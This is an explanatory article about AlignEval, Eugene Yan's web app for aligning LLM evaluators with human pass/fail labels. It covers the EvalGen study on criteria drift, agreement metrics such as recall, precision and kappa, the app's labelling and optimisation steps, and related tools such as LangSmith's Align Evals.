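# AlignEval: Eugene Yan's method for aligning LLM evaluators with human judgment

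## What AlignEval is and the problem it addresses

AlignEval is a free web app for building an LLM evaluator, which is a large language model (LLM) prompted to judge what another model has written. Eugene Yan released it in October 2024. Users upload a file of inputs and outputs, label the outputs as pass or fail, and then write the criterion for a pass. They run the evaluator only after these steps, then compare its verdicts with their labels and try to improve it.

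By then, Yan had spent about a year on evaluation for particular LLM products, testing ways to catch hallucinations (claims with no support in the source material), finetuning models to act as evaluators, and checking how well they worked. In *AlignEval*, the article that launched the app, he complains that evaluations are painful to build and hard to scale, that most teams get them wrong, and that they sometimes delay launches by weeks or months.

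### Product evals and LLM evaluators

An eval, short for evaluation, is a repeatable test of how well an AI system does something. Public benchmarks compare models on a fixed set of tasks. A product eval is narrower and measures whether one product's outputs meet the standard that product needs. For a tool that summarises news, it might test whether each summary is faithful to its article.

Teams run the test again whenever they change something. Yan's *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* (April 2025) compares this routine to the scientific method: look at the outputs, guess why some fail, change the prompt or the model, and measure whether the failures went down. One team Yan watched spent about four weeks building its evaluation set-up while stakeholders worried that this was a distraction from the product. The team then ran dozens of experiments in the next two weeks and a few hundred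 more over the following months, according to Yan's *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (November 2025).

None of that works if a person has to reread several hundred outputs after every change. Software can do some of the judging. Older automatic metrics count the words or short word sequences (n-grams) that an output shares with a reference answer. This is reasonable when there are few correct ways to say something, but a long summary or a conversation has many, and two good summaries of the same article may share little wording. A worse problem is that a summary can be false even when almost every word matches the article. For example, one news article reported that people on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income, and a machine-written summary left out the words "half of".

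LLM evaluators became popular because they can read for meaning quickly. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, an August 2024 review of about two dozen papers, Yan estimates that they can be orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than human annotators. A smaller classifier trained for one task may be faster still, but training it takes a good deal of labelled data. AlignEval uses what the review calls direct scoring, in which the evaluator judges one output at a time. Other set-ups ask the evaluator to choose the better of two outputs or to compare an output with a reference answer. Yan recommends direct scoring for fairly objective questions, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, because the better of two summaries may still contain an error.

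### Why the evaluator itself needs checking

An LLM evaluator has the same weaknesses as the LLM it grades. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) points out that small changes in the wording or layout of a grading prompt can shift the verdicts, yet many tools ask users to trust them. The paper describes a preprint in which MIT researchers claimed that GPT-4 could ace MIT's electrical engineering and computer science exam. Other researchers debunked the claim within hours, in part because the result relied on GPT-4 to grade itself.

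Shankar and colleagues observe that the only way to be sure of an evaluator on every output is to have a person label every output, which would make the evaluator unnecessary. A team can instead label a sample, compare the evaluator's judgments with those labels, and decide from that how far to trust the evaluator on the rest.

Yan's review has a good example of what such a check can reveal, though it is dated because it concerns a model from early 2023. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo an article and a summary and asked whether the article supported everything in the summary. They used six datasets that already had human verdicts, and they counted hedged answers such as "partially consistent" as inconsistent. When prompted to reason step by step, the model beat every earlier method they compared it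 with on three of the six datasets.

Luo and colleagues then looked at good and bad summaries separately. In five of the six datasets, the model recognised more than 95% of the consistent summaries but did poorly on the inconsistent ones. Yan says it caught 30 to 60% of the inconsistent summaries, which looks like a rough reading of a chart. Luo and colleagues also published balanced accuracy, the average of the two recognition rates. Working back from it gives about a quarter of the inconsistent summaries in the weakest of those five datasets and at least two thirds in the strongest, still below the rate for consistent summaries.

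They attributed this to the model's reliance on similar wording. The summary that dropped "half of" comes from their study, where gpt-3.5-turbo passed it. When they showed the model the same sentence next to the correct one, it chose the correct one and named the missing proportion. So the model could detect the difference, but it failed to do so when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide this kind of failure. In the version of the SummEval dataset that Luo and colleagues used, 90.6% of the summaries are consistent, so an evaluator that passed every summary would score 90.6% without catching any of the inconsistent ones. Most products close to launch also produce many good outputs and a few bad ones, and the purpose of the test is to find the bad ones.

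How much of this persists in later models depends on the model and the task. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two summary datasets and found that they matched the original human labels 86 to 89% of the time. About half the summaries in one dataset are defective, so passing everything there would have scored close to 50%. But the two models and the label did not all agree on 41 summaries in that dataset. Only GPT-5 Mini had passed 11 of these, and the human adjudicators upheld none of those passes.

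Evaluators do much worse on other tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested validators on LLM-written feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The validators accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, the direction of the error differed between judge models. Fanar missed violations between five and twenty times as often as it raised false alarms, depending on the prompt, while ChatGPT raised more false alarms than it missed violations. A team cannot tell from a model's name which way its evaluator will err, so it has to measure this on its own data.

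### Measuring agreement with a person's labels

In AlignEval's name and the writing about it, "alignment" means agreement between the evaluator's verdicts and a person's labels. This differs from its meaning in the field of AI alignment, which concerns whether an AI system's goals and behaviour are what people intend.

An evaluator can also agree with a label that is wrong. Atasoy and colleagues had adjudicators review cases where their two models agreed with each other but not with the original label. They sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. The adjudicators, two of the paper's authors, could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. Even so, a fair number of the original labels were probably wrong, and an evaluator that matched them all would have repeated the errors.

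Comparing a verdict with a label has four possible outcomes, and the confusion matrix is the table of their counts. AlignEval codes a pass as 0 and a fail as 1, and treats fail as the "positive" class. As in a medical test, "positive" means that what you are looking for is present. Here, that is a defect, meaning an output that the person labelled as a fail.

| | Evaluator's verdict: fail | Evaluator's verdict: pass |
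|---|---|---|
| **Person's label: fail** | True positive (TP), a defect caught | False negative (FN), a defect missed |
| **Person's label: pass** | False positive (FP), a good output wrongly flagged | True negative (TN), a good output passed |

All the metrics come from these four counts.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of the defects that the evaluator flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of the flagged outputs that really are defects.
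- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of the good outputs that the evaluator wrongly flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is low whenever either of them is low.
- Cohen's kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

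The observed agreement Po is accuracy, (TP + TN) divided by the number of outputs. To calculate Pe, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) multiplies the share of outputs to which the person gave a verdict by the share to which the evaluator gave the same verdict, then adds up the products for all verdicts. If the person and the evaluator both pass nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if the evaluator has no skill, and kappa corrects for this.

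AlignEval displays recall, precision, F1 and kappa along with the four counts, which a user can use to calculate the false positive rate. (Yan's review describes the 95% result for gpt-3.5-turbo as high precision for good summaries. In the terms above, it is recall on the good summaries, which is one minus the false positive rate.) Yan prefers such metrics to the correlation coefficients that many papers report because he finds a correlation hard to translate into what will happen in production. A team wants to know how many bad responses will get past the evaluator, which recall measures directly.

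There is some disagreement about which of these metrics to use when choosing between two evaluators. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that F1 ignores true negatives, so an evaluator can judge good outputs poorly and still score well. Precision has a related problem because it falls as defects become rarer, even if the evaluator's behavior doesn't change. They also object to kappa because it was made for comparing two annotators, and correcting for chance is irrelevant when one of the two is the truth. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average that Luo and colleagues reported.

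Their argument starts from a particular use, in which a team runs an evaluator over many outputs and reports how often a model fails. The defect rate that the evaluator reports is then

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Missed defects lower the measured defect rate and false alarms raise it, so both errors matter equally to anyone comparing two versions of a product by their defect rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly argues that the raw accuracy figure from an imperfect judge is generally biased, and that correcting it requires a set of outputs assessed by both people and the judge. The objection to F1 is weaker for a team that mostly wants to stop bad outputs from reaching users, since a missed defect matters more to that team than a false alarm. The objection to kappa relies on the labels being correct,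 which is a strong assumption when they are one person's verdicts on a few dozen outputs.

### Chronology

- **April 2024.** Shankar and colleagues publish *Who Validates the Validators?*, which introduces a prototype called EvalGen and the finding that people work out their criteria partly by grading outputs.
- **August 2024.** Yan publishes the review of research on LLM evaluators.
- **October 2024.** Yan releases AlignEval, with an article that quotes Shankar and colleagues in support of labelling first.
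- **July 2025.** LangChain adds a feature called Align Evals to LangSmith, its platform for testing and debugging LLM applications. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) credits an article by Yan as the inspiration.
- **November 2025.** Yan publishes *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, which keeps the core of the method and asks for considerably more labelled failures.

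## Why the criteria come after the data

AlignEval makes users label outputs before they can write a criterion. Yan's main support for this order is *Who Validates the Validators?*, in which Shankar and colleagues built a tool called EvalGen and watched nine developers use it.

### How EvalGen works

A developer uses EvalGen to build automatic pass-or-fail checks for the outputs of one prompt. Some checks are short Python functions, which suit criteria such as a word limit. Others are prompts for an LLM evaluator, which suit fuzzier criteria such as tone.

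1. The developer chooses how to start. They can ask an LLM to infer criteria from the prompt, write criteria themselves, or grade at least five outputs first.
2. GPT-4 suggests criteria in plain language. The developer edits, deletes or adds to them, and decides whether code or an LLM should check each one.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. EvalGen runs them on all the outputs and drops any that crash.
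4. While this is happening, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that look bad and outputs that look good, going by which candidate checks they failed. A failure counts for more if the check passes most other outputs.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades. A report card then shows the developer how good the match is.

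In EvalGen, each grade covers the whole output. A thumbs-up counts as a pass on every criterion, but a thumbs-down alone doesn't show which criterion the output failed. So a good word-count check can look poor when most of the bad outputs failed for other reasons. Four of the nine developers wanted to grade each criterion separately.

Shankar and colleagues use two rates to measure how well a set of checks matches the grades. An output fails the set if it fails any check.

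- Coverage = bad outputs that fail the set / all bad outputs
- False failure rate = good outputs that fail the set / all good outputs

Coverage is the recall of defects, and the false failure rate is the false positive rate. EvalGen combines them into one alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and (1 − false failure rate). An output fails if it fails any one check, so adding a check can raise either rate but can't lower it.

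Yan's 2024 review describes the false failure rate as one minus precision, which is a different quantity, although the same passage later calls it a false positive rate. The difference can be large. In one of the paper's tests, the checks caught 9 of 27 bad outputs and wrongly failed about 6 of 57 good ones. The false failure rate was about 10%, while one minus precision was about 6/15, or 40%.

### The comparison with SPADE

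Some of the same researchers had already built a system that generates checks without asking the developer anything. In *SPADE* (2024), GPT-4 sorts the edits between successive versions of a prompt into categories, then writes Python checks from the prompt and those categories. Shankar and colleagues compared the two systems on GPT-3.5-Turbo outputs for two tasks. One was extracting symptoms, medications and other details from 84 medical records without revealing personal information, and the other was writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products.

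Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades and EvalGen only 16 per task.

| Task | Tool | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Medical records | SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Some of SPADE's extra checks were not useful. It checked the medical summaries for a neutral tone, a criterion the researchers had not chosen for EvalGen. For product descriptions, it wrote a function that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen used an LLM to check that the description was positive throughout.

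Neither system did well in absolute terms. Both missed two thirds of the bad medical outputs, and both wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions. The researchers wanted a false failure rate of at most 10% but had to allow 40% on the product task before SPADE could find any acceptable set.

The result supports letting a person choose the criteria, but it offers little evidence about when they should choose them. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had graded all the outputs. The systems also select their final checks in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

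### Criteria drift

The evidence for this order comes from the user study. Shankar and colleagues used a Twitter post to recruit nine developers with experience building LLM products, and gave each up to 40 minutes with EvalGen. In the supplied task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to identify up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence.

Six developers asked for suggested criteria straight away, and a seventh did so after writing one criterion. The other two graded five to ten outputs first. One of them chose to grade first because it seemed to need the least thinking, but then found rules that the prompt didn't contain. A developer who had not graded first told the researchers they should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

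The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to do some grading to work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes "criteria drift". They saw two kinds of change and list the same five developers for both.

Sometimes developers saw a new type of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it. At other times they kept a criterion but changed what it meant. For example, two developers required extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns.

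Hashtags caused similar trouble. Some outputs copied a hashtag from the tweet, while others gave only the name, "Nike" instead of "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said one developer who was reconsidering the rule. Of two others, one wanted no entities taken from hashtags, and the other accepted them without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and so matched only the latter's grades.

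At the end, the developers rated how well the checks aligned with their grades. The ratings ran from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to the developers' uncertainty about their own criteria. The two who had graded first gave 4 and 5, but two people are too few to compare with the other seven.

The researchers concluded from this that nobody can fully settle the criteria until people have judged some of the outputs. They also doubted that more time would make the criteria stable. If people fit their criteria to the outputs they see, a new model or prompt could change the criteria again. The researchers compared this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they see more students' mistakes.

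*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same finding from 12 practitioners who used an LLM to score essays, products, CVs or patients for triage. The participants discovered criteria gradually as they worked with the scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. This extends the finding to other tasks, though three of the researchers also worked on the EvalGen paper and the sample is again small.

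### Yan's argument for looking first

In the article that launched AlignEval, Yan says he has seen many teams write elaborate criteria without looking at any outputs. He thinks this leads to some criteria that are irrelevant, such as a generic "helpfulness" score or a check for spelling mistakes that the model hardly ever makes. Others are unattainable because the technology isn't ready, as with autonomous agents in 2023. Both kinds take effort away from defects that occur fairly often.

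Yan then quotes Shankar and colleagues' conclusion about criteria and says the solution is to work backward from the data. His heading is "Align AI to human. Calibrate human to AI. Repeat." Aligning the AI means adjusting the evaluator until it agrees with the person's labels, and calibrating the human means adjusting what the person asks for based on what the model produces.

The claim about irrelevant criteria rests on Yan's experience, but it is plausible. A team that has read 100 outputs without finding a spelling mistake has good reason not to build a spelling check. But the same reasoning applies equally to rare defects that do serious harm. If one output in 500 leaks a customer's address, someone who reads 100 random outputs has only an 18% chance of seeing a leak. Frequency is a sensible way to prioritize defects only when they do about the same amount of harm.

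The claim about unattainable criteria goes out of date quickly as models improve. Evaluating coding agents is now common enough that Shankar and Hamel Husain, who teach a course on evals together, cover it in their FAQ. A team that lowered its expectations for a 2023 model would need to raise them again.

Yan is close to the people whose finding he uses. He thanks Shankar in the 2024 review, and in the AlignEval article he thanks both Shankar and Husain for feedback on early demos. Both articles now advertise their course. On 25 September 2024 he presented the EvalGen paper at the Latent Space paper club and showed a prototype with labeling, evaluation and optimization modes, according to the club's notes, *Validating The LLM Validators with Shreya* (2024). Shankar joined the discussion. These ties probably made the app better, but they also mean that agreement between Yan, Husain and Shankar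 isn't three independent confirmations.

### Does grading have to come first?

The user study doesn't show whether grading first leads to better checks than writing criteria first, because the developers chose their own order and the researchers didn't compare the quality of the resulting checks. Grading first also didn't stop the drift, since one of the two developers who did it was among the five whose criteria kept changing.

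The study also provides some evidence that criteria can come before the data. GPT-4 inferred its suggested criteria from the prompt, and eight of the nine developers were pleased to find that these reflected what they wanted. Many of the criteria were therefore available before anyone had graded an output. One developer who at first thought seven suggestions were too many deleted some and added none. The suggestions may have anchored people, but the study can't rule out the simpler explanation that the prompt already contained most of what mattered.

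Yan's review also describes a study of EvalLM, a tool in which users define criteria, and an LLM then scores outputs against them and suggests ways to refine, merge or split the criteria. People using EvalLM looked at about 20 outputs and made about 23 changes to their criteria, compared with 10 outputs and 13 changes when evaluating by hand. They also felt their criteria were clearer. So people who write criteria early can still revise them a great deal, at least when a tool suggests changes.

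*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building an educational chatbot, is a possible counterexample. Experts used the chatbot directly and made no major structural changes to the criteria afterwards. But they also compared its outputs with an LLM evaluator's ratings during the project, so they may have learned from the data that way.

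It is also hard to tell a changed criterion from an inconsistent grader. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the overall ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would be perfect consistency, yet the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an LLM evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to pick new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. Judging research ideas is harder than checking entities in tweets, but some of what looks like drift in EvalGen could also be graders applying the same standard inconsistently.

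Good evidence shows that people revise their criteria when they see outputs. The evidence is much weaker on whether they must start without any criteria, as AlignEval requires, or could start with a rough draft and expect to change it.

### Learning a requirement and relaxing one

The phrase "calibrate human to AI" covers changes that a team should treat very differently. A developer who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of failure has learned something about what users need. The hashtag question is similar, because the outputs exposed an ambiguity that the developer had to settle.

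Moving from "all proper nouns" to "most" is more worrying. Shankar and colleagues describe this as reinterpreting the criterion "to better fit the LLM's behavior". The original rule may have been too strict for the purpose, or the developers may have got used to the model's mistakes. In that case, every evaluator built on the relaxed criterion would pass outputs that the developers would once have failed, and the measured defect rate would drop without any improvement in the product.

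One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the team would still want the change if a better model could easily meet the old criterion. The team would if users don't care about an occasional common noun. If the only reason for the change is that the current model can't do better, it would be more honest to keep the criterion and report a high failure rate.

Some requirements should stay fixed regardless of what the outputs show. The medical prompt in the SPADE comparison banned names, ages, genders and ID numbers, and the researchers wanted checks on this to ensure compliance with privacy laws. They knew the requirement before the model had produced anything. Personal information was a common fault in the outputs, which was a reason to enforce the ban rather than relax it. Reading outputs still helps in writing the check, because it shows the odd forms in which personal details appear.

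### Eval-driven development

Six months after releasing AlignEval, Yan endorsed eval-driven development in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*. The approach borrows from the practice of writing software tests before the software. A team defines its success criteria through product evals before it develops an AI feature, then builds a system that passes those evals. This seems to reverse AlignEval's order, in which the criteria come after the data.

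Yan opens the same article by telling teams to look at inputs, outputs and user behaviour, and to label examples of success and failure. This reconciles the two positions for an existing product, since the team can study old outputs before it writes evals for the next version. It doesn't reconcile them for a new feature, which has no outputs to study. Yan says to begin by evaluating a baseline, perhaps a simple prompt, and a team could revise its criteria after reading the baseline's outputs. But he presents the baseline as a benchmark to improve on, and he doesn't tell readers to treat their first criteria as provisional.

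In their FAQ, *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar say teams should generally not practise eval-driven development. They argue that an LLM can fail in too many ways to predict, so a team should write evaluators for errors it has found rather than errors it imagines. They make an exception when the team knows exactly what success looks like, as with a rule never to mention competitors. A privacy rule would also qualify.

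Another reason for holding back a detailed rubric is that reviewers ticking off items can overlook problems that aren't on the list. A support agent might hand refund requests to a human exactly as the policy says, and only someone reading the conversations with an open mind would notice that customers find the process infuriating.

Husain and Shankar recommend error analysis instead. A person reads records of the system's interactions, writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong, groups the notes into types of failure and counts them. They advise reviewing at least the first 30 records without suggestions from an AI, because its guesses could bias the reader. The review continues until new records stop revealing new failures. The team can start with some expectations if it expects to revise them. Husain and Shankar also warn that their FAQ contains "sharp opinions", not universal truths.

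### When a tool picks the evaluator first

AI agents can now do much of the work of building evals, which makes it easier to skip reading the data. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) complain that eval tools steer people toward generic metrics and full automation before they have looked at their data.

Husain gave a detailed example on *Hamel's Blog* in September 2026. He and Isaac Flath tried Anthropic's new eval-building plugin for Claude Code on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. Claude listed several possible failures, asked them to pick one to turn into an evaluator, and recommended the one about the rules for transferring calls. They hadn't read the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether this failure was a real problem or worth the effort. They accepted the recommendation because they thought a typical user would.

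Claude then asked them to skim a long text file and use a separate chat to report any wrong labels. Later it showed them total label counts and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which nobody could answer from the totals. The evaluator checked for four failures at once, and Husain thought ordinary code should check three of them.

Husain did find the plugin impressive at discovering problems, and better than other automated approaches he had seen. His review was based on one informal trial, and he and Shankar offer competing tools, but his complaint is specific and easy to follow. EvalGen also suggests criteria before its user has graded anything, and most of the developers in the study liked that. But they then graded outputs one at a time, with the input and prompt on the same screen, and could see where each check's results differed from their grades. Husain had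 to ask Claude to build a proper view of the conversations. The plugin's author has since told him that it will change in response to the review.

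## How the app works, step by step

AlignEval has four steps. The third, evaluation, unlocks once the user has labelled 20 rows, and the fourth, optimisation, unlocks at 50. Yan supplies sample data for users without their own file. It is based on the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark and has 50 news articles with two summaries each, one faithful to the article and one not. An invented row of the same kind can illustrate the steps. Its article says that a council rejected plans for a stadium, and its summary says that the council approved them.

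### Upload

The user starts with a CSV file, which is a spreadsheet saved as plain text. It has four columns:

- `id` lets the user match results to their own data later.
- `input` is whatever the LLM had to work from, here the article.
- `output` is what the LLM wrote, here the summary.
- `label` is the person's verdict, 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail.

The app displays the file as a table. The main risk at this point is an incomplete input. If the product's LLM read three documents but the file includes only two, a person may fail a claim that the third document supports. The evaluator will see the same two documents and may well fail the claim too, so the mistake will look like agreement.

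According to Yan's to-do list, the app names each table after the uploaded file, and uploading a file with an existing name brings back the existing table. Two strangers who both upload "data.csv" could apparently end up with the same table, which is probably why the app prompts people to rename the sample file. A team with confidential data would have a stronger reason to avoid a shared server, and it can run its own copy because Yan published the code.

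### Labelling

The app shows the input and output, and the user clicks pass or fail. A user who reads the stadium article carefully will notice that the summary reverses the decision and will click fail, which records a 1. Users don't write a criterion or give a reason.

Yan says binary labels are more accurate, take less time and need less mental effort. He points out that DoorDash took a similar approach and that Meta collected binary preferences for its Llama 2 model. The Llama 2 example gives this little support, because a preference is a choice between two outputs rather than a judgment of one. Meta's researchers also found preferences faster to collect than written example answers, but the comparison was not with scoring on a scale.

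His later article makes the better argument that people struggle to agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4 out of 5, even with a detailed rubric, and that an LLM evaluator will struggle too. Stakeholders sometimes ask for finer scores so that they can move the pass mark later, but Yan has never seen this happen. Instead, they ask him to recommend a threshold and then report a pass rate.

Users who label before writing a criterion haven't decided what a pass means, so they may fail outputs for unrelated reasons. One person might fail the stadium summary for reversing the decision and the next summary for being badly written, labelling both 1. When that person later writes a criterion about factual consistency, the evaluator should pass the badly written summary, but the app will count this as a missed defect. The sample data mostly avoids the problem because its summaries come in pairs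 that differ in consistency, whereas a team's own outputs can be bad in many ways at once.

The obvious remedy is to review the early labels once the criterion exists. Yan doesn't mention this step in his launch article, but Shankar and colleagues report that several developers in the EvalGen study realised they needed to change earlier grades and were glad they could.

### Evaluation

Evaluation mode opens after 20 labels. One participant in the EvalGen study had asked for a minimum of 20 examples, but Yan doesn't explain his choice of number, and the match may be a coincidence. He thinks 20 labels are too few to understand the data or measure an evaluator, and suggests labelling 50 to 100 rows before writing the criterion.

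The criterion should cover a single dimension and be scored 0 or 1. Yan's prompt for factual inconsistency started with just two sentences defining a pass and a fail. For the stadium row, it would be enough to say that a summary passes if the article supports all the summary's claims and fails otherwise.

The user then chooses a model and decides whether the evaluator is given both the input and the output or only the output. At release, the available models were OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Anthropic's claude-3-haiku, small models from 2024 that Yan picked because they were cheap, fast and good enough for yes-or-no judgments in a free app. Checking tone of voice needs only the output, and leaving out the input saves money and time and may improve the verdicts. The stadium row needs both, because the summary alone doesn't show that the council voted the other way.

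AlignEval combines the criterion with a prompt that tells the model to think step by step before giving its verdict. For Claude, the prompt marks off separate sections for the reasoning and the 0 or 1, a format that Yan says works 99.9% of the time. For gpt-4o-mini, he used an OpenAI feature that makes the response follow a fixed structure, with an explanation followed by a prediction. The reasoning comes first because an LLM writes its answer from beginning to end, so only reasoning written before the verdict can affect it.

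The user clicks "Evaluate" and gets a prediction and an explanation for each row, along with a panel showing the sample size and the agreement metrics. If the evaluator returns a 1 for the stadium summary, the row is a true positive. If it returns a 0, the row is a false negative, and the explanation may show why. For example, the model may have noted only that both texts concern a council's decision about a stadium. The user could then add a line telling it to check what the council decided, and run the evaluator again.

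Yan warns that with about 20 labels, the metrics can change a lot between runs of the same evaluator because LLM outputs vary. To tell whether an edit helped, a user should first rerun the old version to see how much the scores change without the edit.

### Optimisation

At 50 labels the user can hand the editing over to the app. It works as follows:

1. The app splits the labelled rows into a development set and a test set. With 50 labels, each gets 25.
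2. It runs a number of trials on the development set, trying to raise F1. The model and the choice of fields stay as they were in evaluation mode.
3. After the last trial, it runs the improved evaluator on the test set.

The evaluator's verdict on the stadium row helps guide the trials if the row is in the development set, but counts only in the final check if it is in the test set. A table shows the scores for the trials and for each split, so the user can see whether an improvement on one set carried over to the other.

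Yan discloses little about the trials. He says that the optimiser was in early beta, that it had achieved decent improvements in several use cases, and that it's "not dspy", referring to a framework that searches automatically for better prompts and examples. In the article, he doesn't explain whether a trial rewrites the criterion, adds labelled examples or changes the evaluator in some other way. He also doesn't give the number of trials or the rule for choosing the winner. The component appears in the to-do list as "label-hpo". HPO usually stands for hyperparameter optimisation, a search over settings, but the name doesn't indicate which settings. Users can still inspect the result by opening and copying the full prompt.

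The optimiser targets F1, which weights precision and recall equally. For pass-or-fail tasks, Yan later advised prioritising recall of the fails while keeping precision decent, but his launch article doesn't mention a way to make the optimiser weight recall more heavily.

An optimiser that tries many versions on 25 rows may overfit, finding one that works on those rows but few others. The test set is meant to detect this, but it isn't fully independent. It includes labelled rows on which the user has already seen the evaluator's mistakes in evaluation mode. The user may have edited the criterion to fix those mistakes, and the optimiser starts from that criterion. In the sample data, each article also appears twice, so one of its summaries can be in the optimiser's rows and the other in the test set. A careful team would set aside some labelled rows before writing the first criterion and leave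 them out of the upload.

When the two sets give very different scores, Yan recommends labelling more rows and making sure they are representative of real use and diverse, which includes having a balance of passes and fails. If a product has few defects, one sample can't meet both requirements, because balancing the labels means including far more failures than users would see. Yan also suggests running several evaluators and combining their scores, citing PoLL, a study in which three smaller models together beat GPT-4.

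Yan has since changed his recommended set-up. By November 2025, he was advising people to collect more than 200 labelled outputs, including at least 50 to 100 fails, and to use 75% for development and 25% for the test. That leaves at least 50 rows for the test, twice as many as the app has when optimisation first unlocks.

### How AlignEval differs from EvalGen

| | EvalGen | AlignEval |
|---|---|---|
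| Who writes the criteria | GPT-4 suggests them and the user edits, or the user writes them | The user |
| Number of criteria | Several per task | One |
| Type of check | Python code or an LLM prompt | An LLM prompt |
| When grading happens | While the tool generates checks, with an option to grade at least five outputs before seeing criteria | Before the user writes the criterion, with a minimum of 20 labels |
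| Reasons for the verdicts | The option to grade first includes a prompt for feedback on bad outputs | None |

AlignEval is simpler than EvalGen, and its single criterion avoids the ambiguity of EvalGen's thumbs-down. But a team with five concerns must build five evaluators, each with its own labels. Yan still prefers separate evaluators, combined with a simple rule such as passing an output only if it passes on every dimension. He has never seen a "God Evaluator" that checks 5 to 10 dimensions in one prompt work well.

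AlignEval's lack of code checks matters for some criteria. Shankar and colleagues report that several EvalGen users didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count and preferred to have code check them. A team using AlignEval would do better to write those checks separately.

### The cost of a verdict without a reason

The person labeled the stadium row 1 because the summary reversed the council's decision, but the label doesn't record that reason. If the evaluator also returns a 1 but explains it by objecting to a date that is correct, the app still counts a true positive. None of the metrics in the panel show that the reasons differ.

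In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain describes critique shadowing, a method that records the reasons behind each judgment. A team finds the one person whose judgment matters most for the product, such as a lawyer for a legal assistant. That expert marks each output as pass or fail and writes a critique, which should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The team then puts some of the critiques into the evaluator's prompt as examples.

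Husain used the method at Honeycomb, whose Query Assistant turns plain-English requests into database queries. One user asked for a count per hour, and the assistant wrote a query that covered a single hour. The expert, Phillip Carter, failed it and explained that a "per hour" request needs a range of at least ten hours to show a meaningful pattern. That rule would be very hard to work out from the fail label (1) alone, so an optimiser that sees only verdicts could find it only by chance.

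After three rounds of revision, the evaluator agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time, on data in which about half the queries were bad. That is a good result, but it may overstate how well the evaluator works, because Husain doesn't say whether he measured it on queries he hadn't used to revise the prompt. He also sent Carter the model's critiques and verdicts in a spreadsheet, and Carter filled in his own version. Carter said that seeing the model's reasoning made him realise he had been inconsistent on some edge cases. So some of the increase in agreement may have come from Carter's judgments moving closer to the evaluator's, which may or may not have improved them.

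AlignEval is fast because it doesn't ask for critiques, which take expert time to write. Leaving them out loses more when an expert labels the rows and an engineer writes the criterion than when one person labels the rows and writes the criterion soon afterwards, because that person may still remember why they failed each row. Asking for a sentence on each fail would be a quick compromise, and the EvalGen study suggests that people would welcome it. Shankar and colleagues report that both developers who graded first liked being asked why an output was bad, and that four of the nine developers wanted the tool to use their grades and written feedback when generating checks. Some later tools do collect reasons. Databricks' *Align judges with humans* includes a field for a rationale alongside each human label and recommends detailed explanations.

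Even so, Husain recommended AlignEval as a promising way to improve an evaluator's prompt. He usually edited these prompts by hand and had had little success with optimisers like DSPy.

### LangSmith's Align Evals

LangChain's Align Evals keeps much of Yan's design. People grade a set of outputs, which LangChain calls the "golden set", and the user edits the evaluator's prompt until its scores match the human grades. The screen shows the human and LLM scores side by side, lists disagreements first and keeps the score of the last saved prompt for comparison. Automatic prompt optimisation was planned but not available at launch.

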